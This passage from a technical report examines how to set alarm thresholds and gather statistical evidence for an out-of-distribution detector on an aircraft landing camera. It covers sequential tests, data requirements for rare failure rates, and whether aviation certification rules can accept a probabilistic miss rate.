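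An average run length (ARL) can also conceal early false alarms, according to *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026). A filter that raises a false alarm on the first frame in 1 percent of its runs, and after 34 million frames in the rest, would meet the ARL target of 33 million frames. But the landing camera's filter restarts on each approach, so 1 percent of approaches would have a false alarm.

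*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) addresses this with tests whose probability of a false alarm within m frames is at most m ÷ ARL. With 2,300 frames and an ARL of 33 million, the false alarm probability is at most 7 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, as required. The proof also assumes independent observations.

### Tests valid at any stopping time

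Some tests directly limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm during an approach, however many times the software checks. One kind, a conformal test martingale, starts at 1 and multiplies its value after each frame. The detector first converts the frame's score into a p-value, the share of held-back familiar images that score at least as high. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a version with this multiplier:

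multiplier = ε × p^(ε − 1)

With ε at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the value by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If familiar p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is exactly 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler making fair bets is unlikely to multiply a stake many thousands of times. Ville's inequality makes this precise:

P(the value ever reaches 1 ÷ α) ≤ α

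For the go-around budget, α is 7 × 10⁻⁵, and the software raises an alarm when the test statistic reaches 1 ÷ α, or about 14,300. Six p-values of 0.01 at the start of an approach would be enough, since each multiplies the statistic by 5 and 5⁶ is 15,625.

The guarantee requires the frames to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Time-series data violate this assumption, as Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. In the Markov example, each approach averages 1.4 runs of at least six flagged frames, and any run that came early enough would cause a false alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a small p-value may result from dependence in the data rather than from an unfamiliar input.

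The basic version also takes longer to raise an alarm as the approach goes on, because ordinary frames shrink the value. After 10 seconds of typical familiar frames, an alarm would take about 42 frames with p-values of 0.01. After a minute, it would take about 222, or 7.4 seconds. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. To reduce the delay, they start a new test at every frame and combine the results. In a simulation with independent scores, this shortened it by a factor of up to about 350.

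Cai and Koutsoukos use a sliding window to limit the problem. In a driving simulator, they increased the rain until an automatic braking system misjudged distances. Their detectors raised very few false alarms and responded in less than a second.

The detector should also compare each image with a fixed set of familiar images. Vovk and colleagues instead compare each observation with earlier ones in the same sequence, so after a change the new conditions gradually become normal and the evidence stops growing. On a landing camera, such a test would not detect fog that was present from the first frame.

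#### Calibrating on whole approaches

An engineer can avoid assuming that frames are exchangeable by treating each approach as one observation. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for a two-armed robot. The researchers smoothed the scores over 50 samples, took the highest smoothed score from each successful run and set the threshold at a high quantile of those maximums. Frames within a run can then be correlated without invalidating the threshold, but the runs must still be exchangeable. The researchers warn that changing environments or worn hardware can break this assumption.

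This method needs at least 14,285 familiar approaches to meet a limit of 7 × 10⁻⁵, because even a threshold set at the highest of n maximums only limits the false alarm probability to 1 ÷ (n + 1). *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during the run, which would suit a landing camera whose scores drift during the approach.

*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) keeps a frame-by-frame test but allows successive frames to be correlated. The test measures tracking quality from 0 to 1 in each frame and multiplies a running value by 1 + λ × (tolerance − quality), where λ depends only on past frames. The false alarm guarantee holds if the next frame's expected quality, given everything seen so far, is always at least the tolerance.

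A long stretch of glare could push the expected quality below the tolerance while the position is still accurate. The test would correctly detect low quality, but the crew would get a nuisance alarm. The guarantee therefore covers only alarms that are false by the test's own definition. The test also has a minimum delay. The cap on λ lets one frame multiply the value by at most 1.5, so reaching 14,300 would take at least 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds.

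### What filters have achieved on real sensor data

Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, tested a filter for fire and smoke alarms that requires a detection to persist over several consecutive frames. Without it, the detector raised false alarms on 13 of 25 harmless video clips and caught all 24 fires. With the filter and some checks on single frames, it raised one false alarm and caught 23 fires.

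The single-frame checks on colour, size and confidence account for some of the improvement. On a separate set of still images, they cut false alarms from 19.4 to 8.9 percent, but also detections from 89.7 to 53.6 percent. The video result is encouraging for a surveillance camera, but one false alarm in 25 clips is hundreds of times the landing camera's false alarm budget per approach.

A learned filter made less difference in a test with lidar data from cars. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognize when an object detector had missed a road user, using the detector's internal signals over several frames. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single-frame monitor. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of the frames with errors, it flagged 75.9 percent of the error-free frames, compared with 81.8 percent for the single-frame monitor.

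Lengthening the window helped little. In a related version, using 3.5 seconds of data instead of one frame reduced false flags from 82.6 to 77.4 percent. A likely reason is that neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so they add little new evidence.

### Conditions that the detector never recognizes

Dumitru and Spînu also used repeated frames to read car number plates. Voting across frames raised the number of plates read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33. Most of the remaining failures were plates that the software misread in almost every frame, which voting can't correct.

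The same limit applies to missed detections. If a detector missed each OOD frame independently 5 percent of the time, it would miss 100 frames in a row with a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. But it may miss 5 percent of frames because it never recognizes one kind of condition. The miss probability per encounter is then:

M = f + (1 − f) × r

Among encounters with an unsafe error, f is the share in which the detector never recognizes the condition, and r is the probability that the filter fails to raise a timely alarm in the rest. A better filter can reduce r, but M can't fall below f.

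In the rate equation's worked case, M had to be at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ for a hazardous failure condition. Suppose frosted blur accounts for 1 percent of unsafe encounters, and the detector never recognizes 80 percent of those. Then f is 0.008, about 24 times the limit on M, so even a perfect filter could not meet it. Reducing f requires a better detector or a different kind of check, such as Valentin and colleagues' test of whether the runway's key points are consistent with each other.

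*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, recommends that in a camera system for detecting other aircraft, the neural network process single images and conventional tracking software handle changes over time. This keeps the neural network, which is the hardest part to verify, as small as possible.

Tracking software often uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from previous motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Standard filters assume that measurement errors average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated from frame to frame. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which changing one pixel might fix, from errors that occur where training data is sparse or the task is inherently harder. An isolated error usually disappears in the next frame,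 and the filter can smooth it out. Errors of the second kind tend to persist, so they violate the filter's assumptions and can pull the estimated track away from the true one.

They therefore ask developers to measure average errors separately in different parts of the operating conditions, since a good overall average can hide a weak region. They also call for a careful estimate of the probability that OOD data go undetected, which for the landing camera would include f. For confidentiality, the public version of the report omits the detailed analysis of how tracking and the network work together, so it gives no worked example of this estimate.

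### Tuning the threshold and filter together

A higher frame threshold allows a shorter filter. In the earlier example based on Rice's formula, flagging 0.01 percent of familiar frames instead of 1 percent gives about 0.034 episodes per approach, with an average length of 6.7 frames. If episode lengths follow the Markov pattern, requiring 40 flagged frames in a row would meet the budget and reduce the minimum delay from 3.3 to 1.3 seconds. But with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.99, the detector would flag 33 percent of OOD frames instead of 83 percent, so it would rarely flag 40 in a row.

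An engineer can compare such combinations by plotting the false alarm rate against the average detection delay. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) does this for faults in sensor networks, but it defines the false alarm rate as the share of alarms that are false. For the landing camera, the vertical axis should instead show false alarms per approach. Because an average delay can hide late alarms, the engineer should also include the share of encounters in which the alarm comes after the allowed time or never comes.

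The false alarm rates should come from replaying recorded approaches through the complete filter. When there are too few recordings, resampling can help if it preserves the correlation over time. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) sets CUSUM limits by drawing blocks of consecutive observations instead of single ones. In simulations with complicated correlation, blocks of 50 observations gave better results than a standard correlation model, which represented the data poorly, and longer blocks improved the results further. For the landing camera, each block should be a whole approach, because shorter blocks would split long stretches of glare and make false alarms seem rarer than they are.

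## How much data the rates need

Replaying recorded approaches can give a false alarm rate only if the detector raises a false alarm on some of them. A detector that raises none in a thousand approaches could have a rate of one in 10,000 approaches or one in a billion. The number of approaches replayed therefore limits how low a rate an engineer can claim. Each term in the rate equation needs a different amount of evidence.

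### What a clean record shows

If events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The usual 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 percent. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05:

95 percent upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ T

| Limit | Event-free hours or approaches needed | Time for the example fleet, counting hours | Time for the same fleet, counting approaches |
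|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Less than a day | A day and a half |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 weeks | 5 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 20 years | 40 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 2,000 years | 4,000 years |

The landing camera needs event-free approaches, because each approach counts as one flight hour. The fleet of 500 aircraft flies 1.5 million hours a year but makes only 750,000 approaches.

If one event occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7, so a test for 10⁻⁵ would have to continue to about 470,000 approaches. A system whose true rate is exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of completing the original 300,000 approaches without an event. A system with a true rate one-tenth of the limit would have about a three-in-four chance.

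Misses work the same way, but the engineer counts encounters. The probability of n detections in a row is (1 − M)ⁿ. The hazardous limit in the rate equation required M to be at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. At that value, (1 − M)ⁿ falls to 5 percent after about 9,000 encounters. A Bayesian formula in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* gives practically the same answer. After N successes and no failures, the success probability is at least ω with confidence 1 − ω^(N+1).

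| Quantity | Value to show | Evidence needed, with no events |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, go-around budget | 7 × 10⁻⁵ per approach | 43,000 familiar approaches |
| Unsafe errors on familiar inputs, worked case | 10⁻⁵ per approach | 300,000 familiar approaches |
| Undetected errors on familiar inputs, half the hazardous limit | 5 × 10⁻⁸ per approach | 60 million familiar approaches |
| Miss probability M, worked case | 0.05 | 59 encounters with an unsafe error |
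| Miss probability M, hazardous limit | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,000 encounters with an unsafe error |
| Silent failures of the detector's hardware | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 operating hours |

If the exposure rate E is 10⁻³ and the error probability U is 0.3, about one approach in 3,300 has an encounter with an unsafe error. Collecting 9,000 of these encounters on ordinary flights would take 30 million approaches, the same number needed to test the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷ directly. Splitting the rate into E, U and M therefore reduces the flying needed only if engineers can create encounters on purpose.

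The engineer estimates E and U from counts because neither is close to zero. Ten encounters in 10,000 approaches give an E of 10⁻³ with an upper bound of 1.7 × 10⁻³. Thirty unsafe errors in 100 encounters give a U of 0.3 with an upper bound of about 0.38. With M at 0.05, using both upper bounds raises the rate for unfamiliar inputs from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the FAA's allowance for a major failure condition. This is somewhat pessimistic, since both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once.

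### Counting frames inflates the evidence

Four foggy approaches contain about 9,200 frames. If the detector flagged every frame, a tester who treated frames as independent trials would report a miss probability below 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. But there were only four encounters, and a detector that misses 53 percent of encounters would still detect all four 5 percent of the time.

Durand and colleagues tested their runway detector on 3,488 real images from nine flights. If it had been right on every image, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about 9 × 10⁻⁴ per image when counting images, but 28 percent per flight when counting flights. The researchers did not split images from the same landing sequence between the training and test sets, which avoids testing on near-copies of training images.

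Extra frames from the same approach add some information, but not much. When a share ρ of the variance in scores comes from differences between flights, n frames from one flight are worth at most this many independent frames for estimating the average score:

effective frames = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation ρ between frames in an approach is 0.3, its 2,300 frames provide about as much information as three independent frames. Approaches can also be correlated with each other, so engineers should sample across airports, seasons and weather systems.

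### Two warnings from 1993

Software engineers faced these limits long before aircraft used neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The system's mean time to failure would be 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

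Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten testing enough. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was fixed to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the mission requires a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet that requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

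Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test quickly. The landing camera partly fits this exception, if each approach counts as one input. Simulating 30 million approaches of 77 seconds would take 73 years on one computer running in real time, or 27 days on a thousand computers.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate:

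P(no failure in the next t hours, after t₀ hours without one) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. By the same reasoning, showing that it has an even chance of lasting a billion hours would take a billion hours of testing without a failure.

They also considered how much a good development process adds. If a process has succeeded on all n earlier products, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that it will succeed on the next. After ten successes, the chance of failure would still be about 8 percent, even if the new product resembled the old ones. A new kind of landing monitor would have a shorter record than that.

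Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They acknowledged that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output is correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

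### Multiplying moderate probabilities

Safety engineers usually answer these arguments by saying that they rarely test a very small probability directly. They divide it among the branches of a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident.

In one branch of the FAA's example tree, a catastrophic failure condition requires two failures. One occurs 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour during a 2.5-hour flight, and the other occurs 10⁻⁷ times per hour and can go undetected for ten hours. The probability of both is 1.6 × 10⁻¹² per flight, so demonstrating it directly would take almost two trillion flights. Demonstrating the two rates separately takes about 4.6 million and 30 million component hours, which service records from many aircraft can provide.

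The saving depends on the failures being independent. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and calls for specific studies of it. Butler and Finelli considered the assumption reasonable for separate pieces of hardware with their own power supplies and wiring, but not for software. In their example, three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails if at least two versions fail on the same input. At one input per second, the system's failure rate is 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour if the versions fail independently. If they don't, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

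Moderate testing can't show whether versions fail independently. If each version fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour and two fail together 10⁻⁵ times per hour, a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would claim a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is over 300 times too low.

M is the probability of a miss given an unsafe error, so the rate equation doesn't assume that misses and unsafe errors are independent. But the 9,000 test encounters must then include unsafe errors like those that will occur in service.

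Another way to avoid the data requirement is to add a simple second channel that may be perfect. According to *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, the evidence for such a channel is practical to obtain. However, that evidence would not establish the OOD detector's miss probability.

### Extrapolating the tail of the scores

Extreme value theory offers a way to set a threshold above the highest recorded score. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, describes its use in anomaly detection to estimate very low probabilities. The engineer picks a high score u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed it:

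P(score > τ) ≈ λ × (1 + ξ(τ − u) ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here λ is the share of scores above u, σ is the scale of the excesses, and ξ describes how slowly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential.

Suppose an engineer takes the highest score from each of 10,000 familiar approaches and fits the tail to the top 100. If the estimate of ξ is zero, the threshold for the go-around budget is 4.96σ above u. But with 100 points, ξ has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true value could be 0.2. The false alarm rate would then be 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ per approach, more than four times the budget. A threshold set for a rate of 10⁻⁷ per approach would produce false alarms about 250 times as often as intended.

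The method is therefore useful for extrapolating slightly beyond the data. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method can in principle reach false alarm rates too low to measure in the sample, but tests it only at 10⁻² and 10⁻³. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls the resulting threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". The paper recommends checking the fit on held-out data and accounting for dependence and for differences between calibration and service.

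Frames need a further correction because high scores come in clusters. *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection* (2015) points to the extremal index, which is roughly one divided by the average cluster size. Keeping only the highest score from each approach removes the clustering within it. Neither correction helps if the recordings don't include the glare that will cause the worst scores.

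### Simulating rare cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations by choosing dangerous cases more often than they occur, then giving each a smaller weight:

weight = (probability of the case in service) ÷ (probability of the case in the simulation)

Suppose a landing system fails only in a condition present on one approach in 1,000, and fails on 10 percent of those approaches. Its failure probability is 10⁻⁴ per approach. Ordinary simulation would need about a million approaches to produce 100 failures. If every simulated approach had the condition, about 1,000 would be enough, and each would be given a weight of 0.001.

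Durand and colleagues combined importance sampling with a method that uses earlier results to choose each new test point. They varied the distance to the runway and the angle of the approach path, and fitted a model of where their runway detector failed. After 33 iterations, they estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, above the required maximum of 10⁻⁴ per approach. They stopped early to show what an applicant could do after missing the target. One option was to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway.

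Each of their samples is one camera position, so the estimate is closer to a share of images than to a probability per approach. For simplicity, the researchers also chose two variables that leave out fog and glare. More generally, the weights have to come from real exposure rates, and sampling can't correct for a danger that the simulator doesn't represent. Durand and colleagues ask applicants to validate any simulator by flight test and suggest flying the most informative test points.

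### Starting from a prior belief

A Bayesian analysis can combine test results with earlier evidence, such as experience with similar systems, but its conclusion may then depend mostly on a convenient prior. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a 1,000-hour test supports a median time to failure of a million hours only if the assessor essentially believed that figure already.

Conservative Bayesian inference limits this problem. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80 percent confidence that a failure rate is below some value. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit this belief.

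Suppose an assessor is 80 percent confident that M is at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the required value. The least favourable prior puts the other 20 percent just above 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, where a detector that fails the requirement is hardest to identify. Reaching 95 percent confidence that M meets the requirement then takes about 5,200 encounters without a miss, compared with 9,000 before. If the assessor starts with 90 percent confidence, it takes about 2,500.

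The saving is worthwhile, but the 80 percent needs its own evidence. It is hard to see where that evidence would come from for an OOD detector, because miss rates vary so much between conditions.

### Conformal thresholds and a flight-test monitor

A conformal threshold requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. If n calibration flights and the next flight are exchangeable, the next flight's highest score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks, so it has a 1 ÷ (n + 1) chance of being the highest of all, assuming no ties. A conformal test therefore can't guarantee a false alarm level below 1 ÷ (n + 1), which is why calibrating on whole approaches required at least 14,285 approaches to meet the go-around budget.

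Even this guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. If the engineer sets the threshold at the highest score in one particular set of 14,285 approaches, the true false alarm probability has a 37 percent chance of exceeding the budget. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 43,000 approaches, the same number as a clean record requires.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) applied the method to misses in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*. Their monitor warns a test pilot to abandon a manoeuvre before the aircraft becomes unsafe. They defined unsafe as a sideways acceleration of at least 0.5 g, and simulated flights with randomly varied aircraft characteristics until they had 50 unsafe ones. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and compares it with the nearest safe and unsafe examples.

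For a permitted miss rate ε, they choose the threshold by ranking the N unsafe examples and taking number k:

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

The monitor's miss rate stayed below the permitted level when the procedure was repeated with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested on 500 simulated flights. But with 50 examples, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2 percent. A 1 percent target would require a 51st example, so the monitor could guarantee it only by always raising an alarm.

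By the same calculation, the landing camera requires 19 unsafe encounters for an M of 0.05 and 2,999 for the hazardous limit. The guarantee does not cover false alarms, which Feldman and colleagues measured separately on safe flights. It also assumes that the real aircraft resembles a random draw from the simulated ones. The corresponding assumption for the landing camera is that future unsafe encounters will resemble those already collected.

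### Why misses are harder to measure

Ordinary flights provide all the data needed to estimate the false alarm rate. The example fleet makes 43,000 approaches in about three weeks, most of them in familiar conditions. An engineer can compare each alarm with an accurate record of the aircraft's position to decide whether it was justified.

Engineers need encounters with out-of-distribution conditions to estimate a missed detection rate, and they can stage these encounters if they know the condition. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), testers re-enact a rare traffic encounter 1,000 times on a track, varying it at random according to a learned distribution. The estimated failure probability is (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), or about 0.001 if nothing fails. The 95 percent upper bound would be 0.003. Airlines could fly repeated approaches with a dirty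 lens or into a low sun, but testing a few such conditions shows little about how often the detector would miss others.

Dividing the evidence by condition helps direct testing. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-related learned components, estimates a separate failure probability for each situation because demonstrating rare events through mileage alone is impractical. If dirty lenses accounted for 1 percent of unsafe encounters, a miss probability of 0.01 in those encounters would add 10⁻⁴ to M. About 300 staged encounters with dirty lenses and no misses would support the 0.01 figure.

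No such sample exists for conditions that nobody foresaw. Good-Turing estimates can suggest how often new conditions will appear, but not whether the detector will recognize them. Developers often substitute artificial corruptions, but tests by Dario and colleagues showed that the measured miss rate depends heavily on which corruptions they choose. Developers also can't tell from the corrupted images which of them an unforeseen condition would resemble.

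Measuring how well a dataset covers the operating conditions doesn't solve this yet. EASA's *MLEAP* (2024), a research project by Airbus Protect and two partners, tested methods for assessing whether data are complete and representative. None measured either property directly, and all needed expert interpretation. The project also tried generalization bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can perform on new data from the same source, but these were inconclusive for deep neural networks.

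### Recording in shadow mode

Before crews use the landing camera, an airline can run it in shadow mode. The runway finder and detector operate on normal flights, but the crew sees neither the guidance nor the alarms. Engineers later compare the recorded positions with those from satellite navigation or the airport's landing system.

Fifty aircraft from the example fleet would make 75,000 approaches a year. If no events occurred, they could test the go-around budget in seven months, a rate of 10⁻⁵ for unsafe errors in four years, and the hazardous limit in 400 years. The recordings would also provide exposure rates, episode lengths and correlation times.

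The recorder should keep every score and the images from all approaches on which the camera-based position estimate was wrong. Saving images only when the detector raises a flag would lose the images of missed detections. Images from a random sample of the other approaches would help engineers find unfamiliar conditions in which the runway finder was still right. Shadow mode can't show how crews respond to alarms, and it covers only the weather and airports that the airline already accepts.

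### Relaxing restrictions after entry into service

The FAA's guidance allows some evidence to arrive after certification. Under paragraph 7.9.1 of AC 25.1309-1B, engineers who can't validate data or assumptions critical to a result should add conservatism to the analysis or design. They can instead show that the conclusion doesn't depend on the uncertain values.

Paragraph 7.9.2 covers new systems that lack adequate validation data. If the manufacturer has added extra conservatism, it may use data from normal in-service follow-up to ease the consequences of that conservatism. The FAA's example is a longer interval between system checks. A landing camera might enter service with a self-test before every flight and approval only for approaches where the pilots can see the runway. Later data could justify fewer self-tests or use in lower visibility. The paragraph doesn't allow a manufacturer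 to start with an optimistic miss rate and verify it later.

Service experience also addresses doubts about the safety analysis. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90 percent of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10 percent have one of 10⁻². A passenger on a new type would face a risk of up to about 10⁻³ per flight, almost all of it from the chance that the analysis was wrong. If a separate argument guaranteed that even the bad types had an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁴, the risk would fall to about 10⁻⁵.

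Flights without an accident further reduce the estimated risk from the bad types. If nobody knows how bad the bad types are, then after n such flights those types contribute at most about 0.04 ÷ n to the risk of the next flight. This limit is 4 × 10⁻⁶ after 10,000 flights and 4 × 10⁻⁸ after a million. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related approach called confidence bootstrapping, which expands the use of a system in stages as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

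Retraining the runway finder or moving to new airports weakens the earlier evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an autonomous vehicle's past record increases confidence in its reliability in a new setting, starting from 80 percent. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence was 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 such scenarios from the old setting raised it only to 89.9 percent, and more old data would have added little. An airline should therefore resume shadow recording after each major update and keep its original images so that engineers can replay them through the new model.

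## Whether certification can accept the calculated rate

An airline could record enough approaches to support a missed detection rate, and an authority could still refuse to use it. The objection is that safety engineers don't assign probabilities to this kind of event. It has three premises:

1. A failure is an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. Errors, such as design mistakes, may cause failures but are not failures themselves.
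2. Engineers deal with software errors through development assurance and give them no probability.
3. A detector that misses an unfamiliar image is working as its developers built it. Nothing has broken, so the miss must come from a development error.

If all three are true, the calculation should not include M, the probability that no alarm comes in time for an unsafe error during an encounter. The manufacturer would have to remove the error rather than estimate how often it matters.

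### Errors, failures and failure conditions

The first premise follows the FAA's definitions closely. Under those definitions, it is a failure if a connector works loose and the camera image goes black, and an error if an engineer sets the detector's threshold too high.

But the hourly limits apply to failure conditions, which by definition can result from errors as well as failures. Analysts calculating the rate have to include every combination of "failures and events" that contributes to the condition. The FAA defines an event as any occurrence or condition that affects airplane safety, which is broad enough to cover a missed detection.

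The objection has stronger support in the circular's historical appendix, where the FAA restricts the numerical limits to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, without defining the term. A relay qualifies because thousands of similar relays fail at a fairly steady rate, while an undiscovered design mistake doesn't because nobody knows how many such mistakes remain. The dispute is therefore over whether a detector's miss rate is steady enough to count as statistically controllable.

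### Why software errors have no probability

Development assurance is planned work to build confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively or inspect it directly. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for a complex system, so manufacturers check that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. Industry standards use levels to match the rigor of this work to the severity of a malfunction, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition down to D for a minor one.

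The FAA's main guidance on errors does not explain how to calculate their probability. DO-178, the airborne software standard that the agency recognizes, states explicitly that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it. This makes sense for conventional programs, because developers fix the errors they know about and can't count the rest.

An OOD detector doesn't fit this reasoning well. Its developers know it will miss some unfamiliar images and can count the misses in a labelled test set, but they can't correct all of them. The second premise describes current practice fairly, but that practice rests on the assumption that known errors can be fixed.

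EASA's version of development assurance for machine learning, called "learning assurance", already depends partly on statistics. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that it covers the actions that give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The goal is for the model to reach its required level of performance, which for a model that finds runways would be something like a maximum error rate.

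### Whether a miss is a development error

The third premise depends on the requirement. If the detector has to flag every encounter with heavy fog, a miss violates the requirement, and either the design or the requirement is wrong. If it has to flag 95 percent of these encounters and flags 96 percent, it meets the requirement, and its misses are neither failures nor errors.

Safety analysts would treat it as a failure condition if this detector stayed silent and the aircraft followed a wrong position, though a strict reader could conclude otherwise. In its windshear example, the FAA counts false alerts as potential failures, whether or not a part has broken. Cima and colleagues list failure conditions for a camera system that detects other aircraft, including wrong guidance that the crew doesn't notice, whatever its cause.

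In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical system, at the most demanding assurance level, in which neural networks help to keep an aircraft on the runway centerline after touchdown. A network may give a wrong answer on an ordinary image that it has never seen before. They call this acceptable behaviour for a network, since nobody expects perfect accuracy, but still classify it as a failure condition of the software component because they judge it by its possible effect on the aircraft.

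Section 25.1309(a) separately requires equipment to function properly in the airplane's operating conditions, including weather that the airplane can reasonably be expected to meet. The FAA accepts tests, analysis or comparable service experience as evidence. A landing camera approved for use in rain would break this rule if it often gave wrong positions in rain, even if every part worked as built. Misses left out of the failure calculation would therefore still have to be assessed under this rule.

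### The precedent of automatic landing

Aviation regulators already set probability limits for one function that can miss its target while working as designed, automatic landing. Even without a fault, an automatic landing system doesn't put the aircraft down at the same point every time, because wind, turbulence, aircraft weight and small bends in the radio guidance beam vary between landings. The FAA's AC 120-28D and EASA's CS-AWO, which cover landings in very low visibility, limit how often this variation may take the aircraft outside a safe area. For example, the outer landing gear may touch down more than 70 feet from the runway centerline on only about one landing in a million.

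Manufacturers demonstrate this mainly by simulation. They draw the wind and other variables from agreed distributions, simulate many landings, study the spread of touchdown points and check the simulator against flight tests. Nobody treats a landing at the edge of that spread as a software error. Satellite navigation is a similar precedent, because its permitted 0.001 probability of a missed detection applies to receivers that are working correctly.

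The landing camera's manufacturer could follow the same steps, with agreed distributions of visibility, sun angle and runway type. Cima and colleagues provide a theoretical basis by treating a learned model as a sensor. Individual measurements are noisy, but the average error has a bound:

average error in service < average error measured in development + margin

The margin shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The bound holds if the development and service images are independent samples from the same distribution.

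### Where the comparison weakens

Engineers can describe wind with a few measured quantities, but a 512 by 512 pixel colour image contains 786,432 values. Cima and colleagues note that realistic images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, and that this part is difficult to characterize. A developer can match the share of dark or foggy images to what aircraft meet in service, but the images may still differ from those in service in some way nobody thought to measure.

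Tests by Paul and colleagues show how much such a difference can matter. They used simulated images from one airport and combined each network's mean squared errors in position and heading into one score. A network trained on morning images scored 2.3 on other morning images and 103 at night. A network trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images scored 15.7 at night, still four to six times its score in the other conditions. These errors can be measured, as the automatic landing argument requires, but only by someone who knows that the time of day matters and has collected images at night.

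The European automatic landing rules set a second limit so that a low average cannot hide a high risk in one condition. This limit is ten times looser than the first and applies when one variable stays at its most adverse value while the others vary normally. The landing camera would do badly on such a test. In the rate equation's worked case, the rate for unfamiliar inputs is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. If an unfamiliar condition were always present, the rate would be 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 per approach, a thousand times higher.

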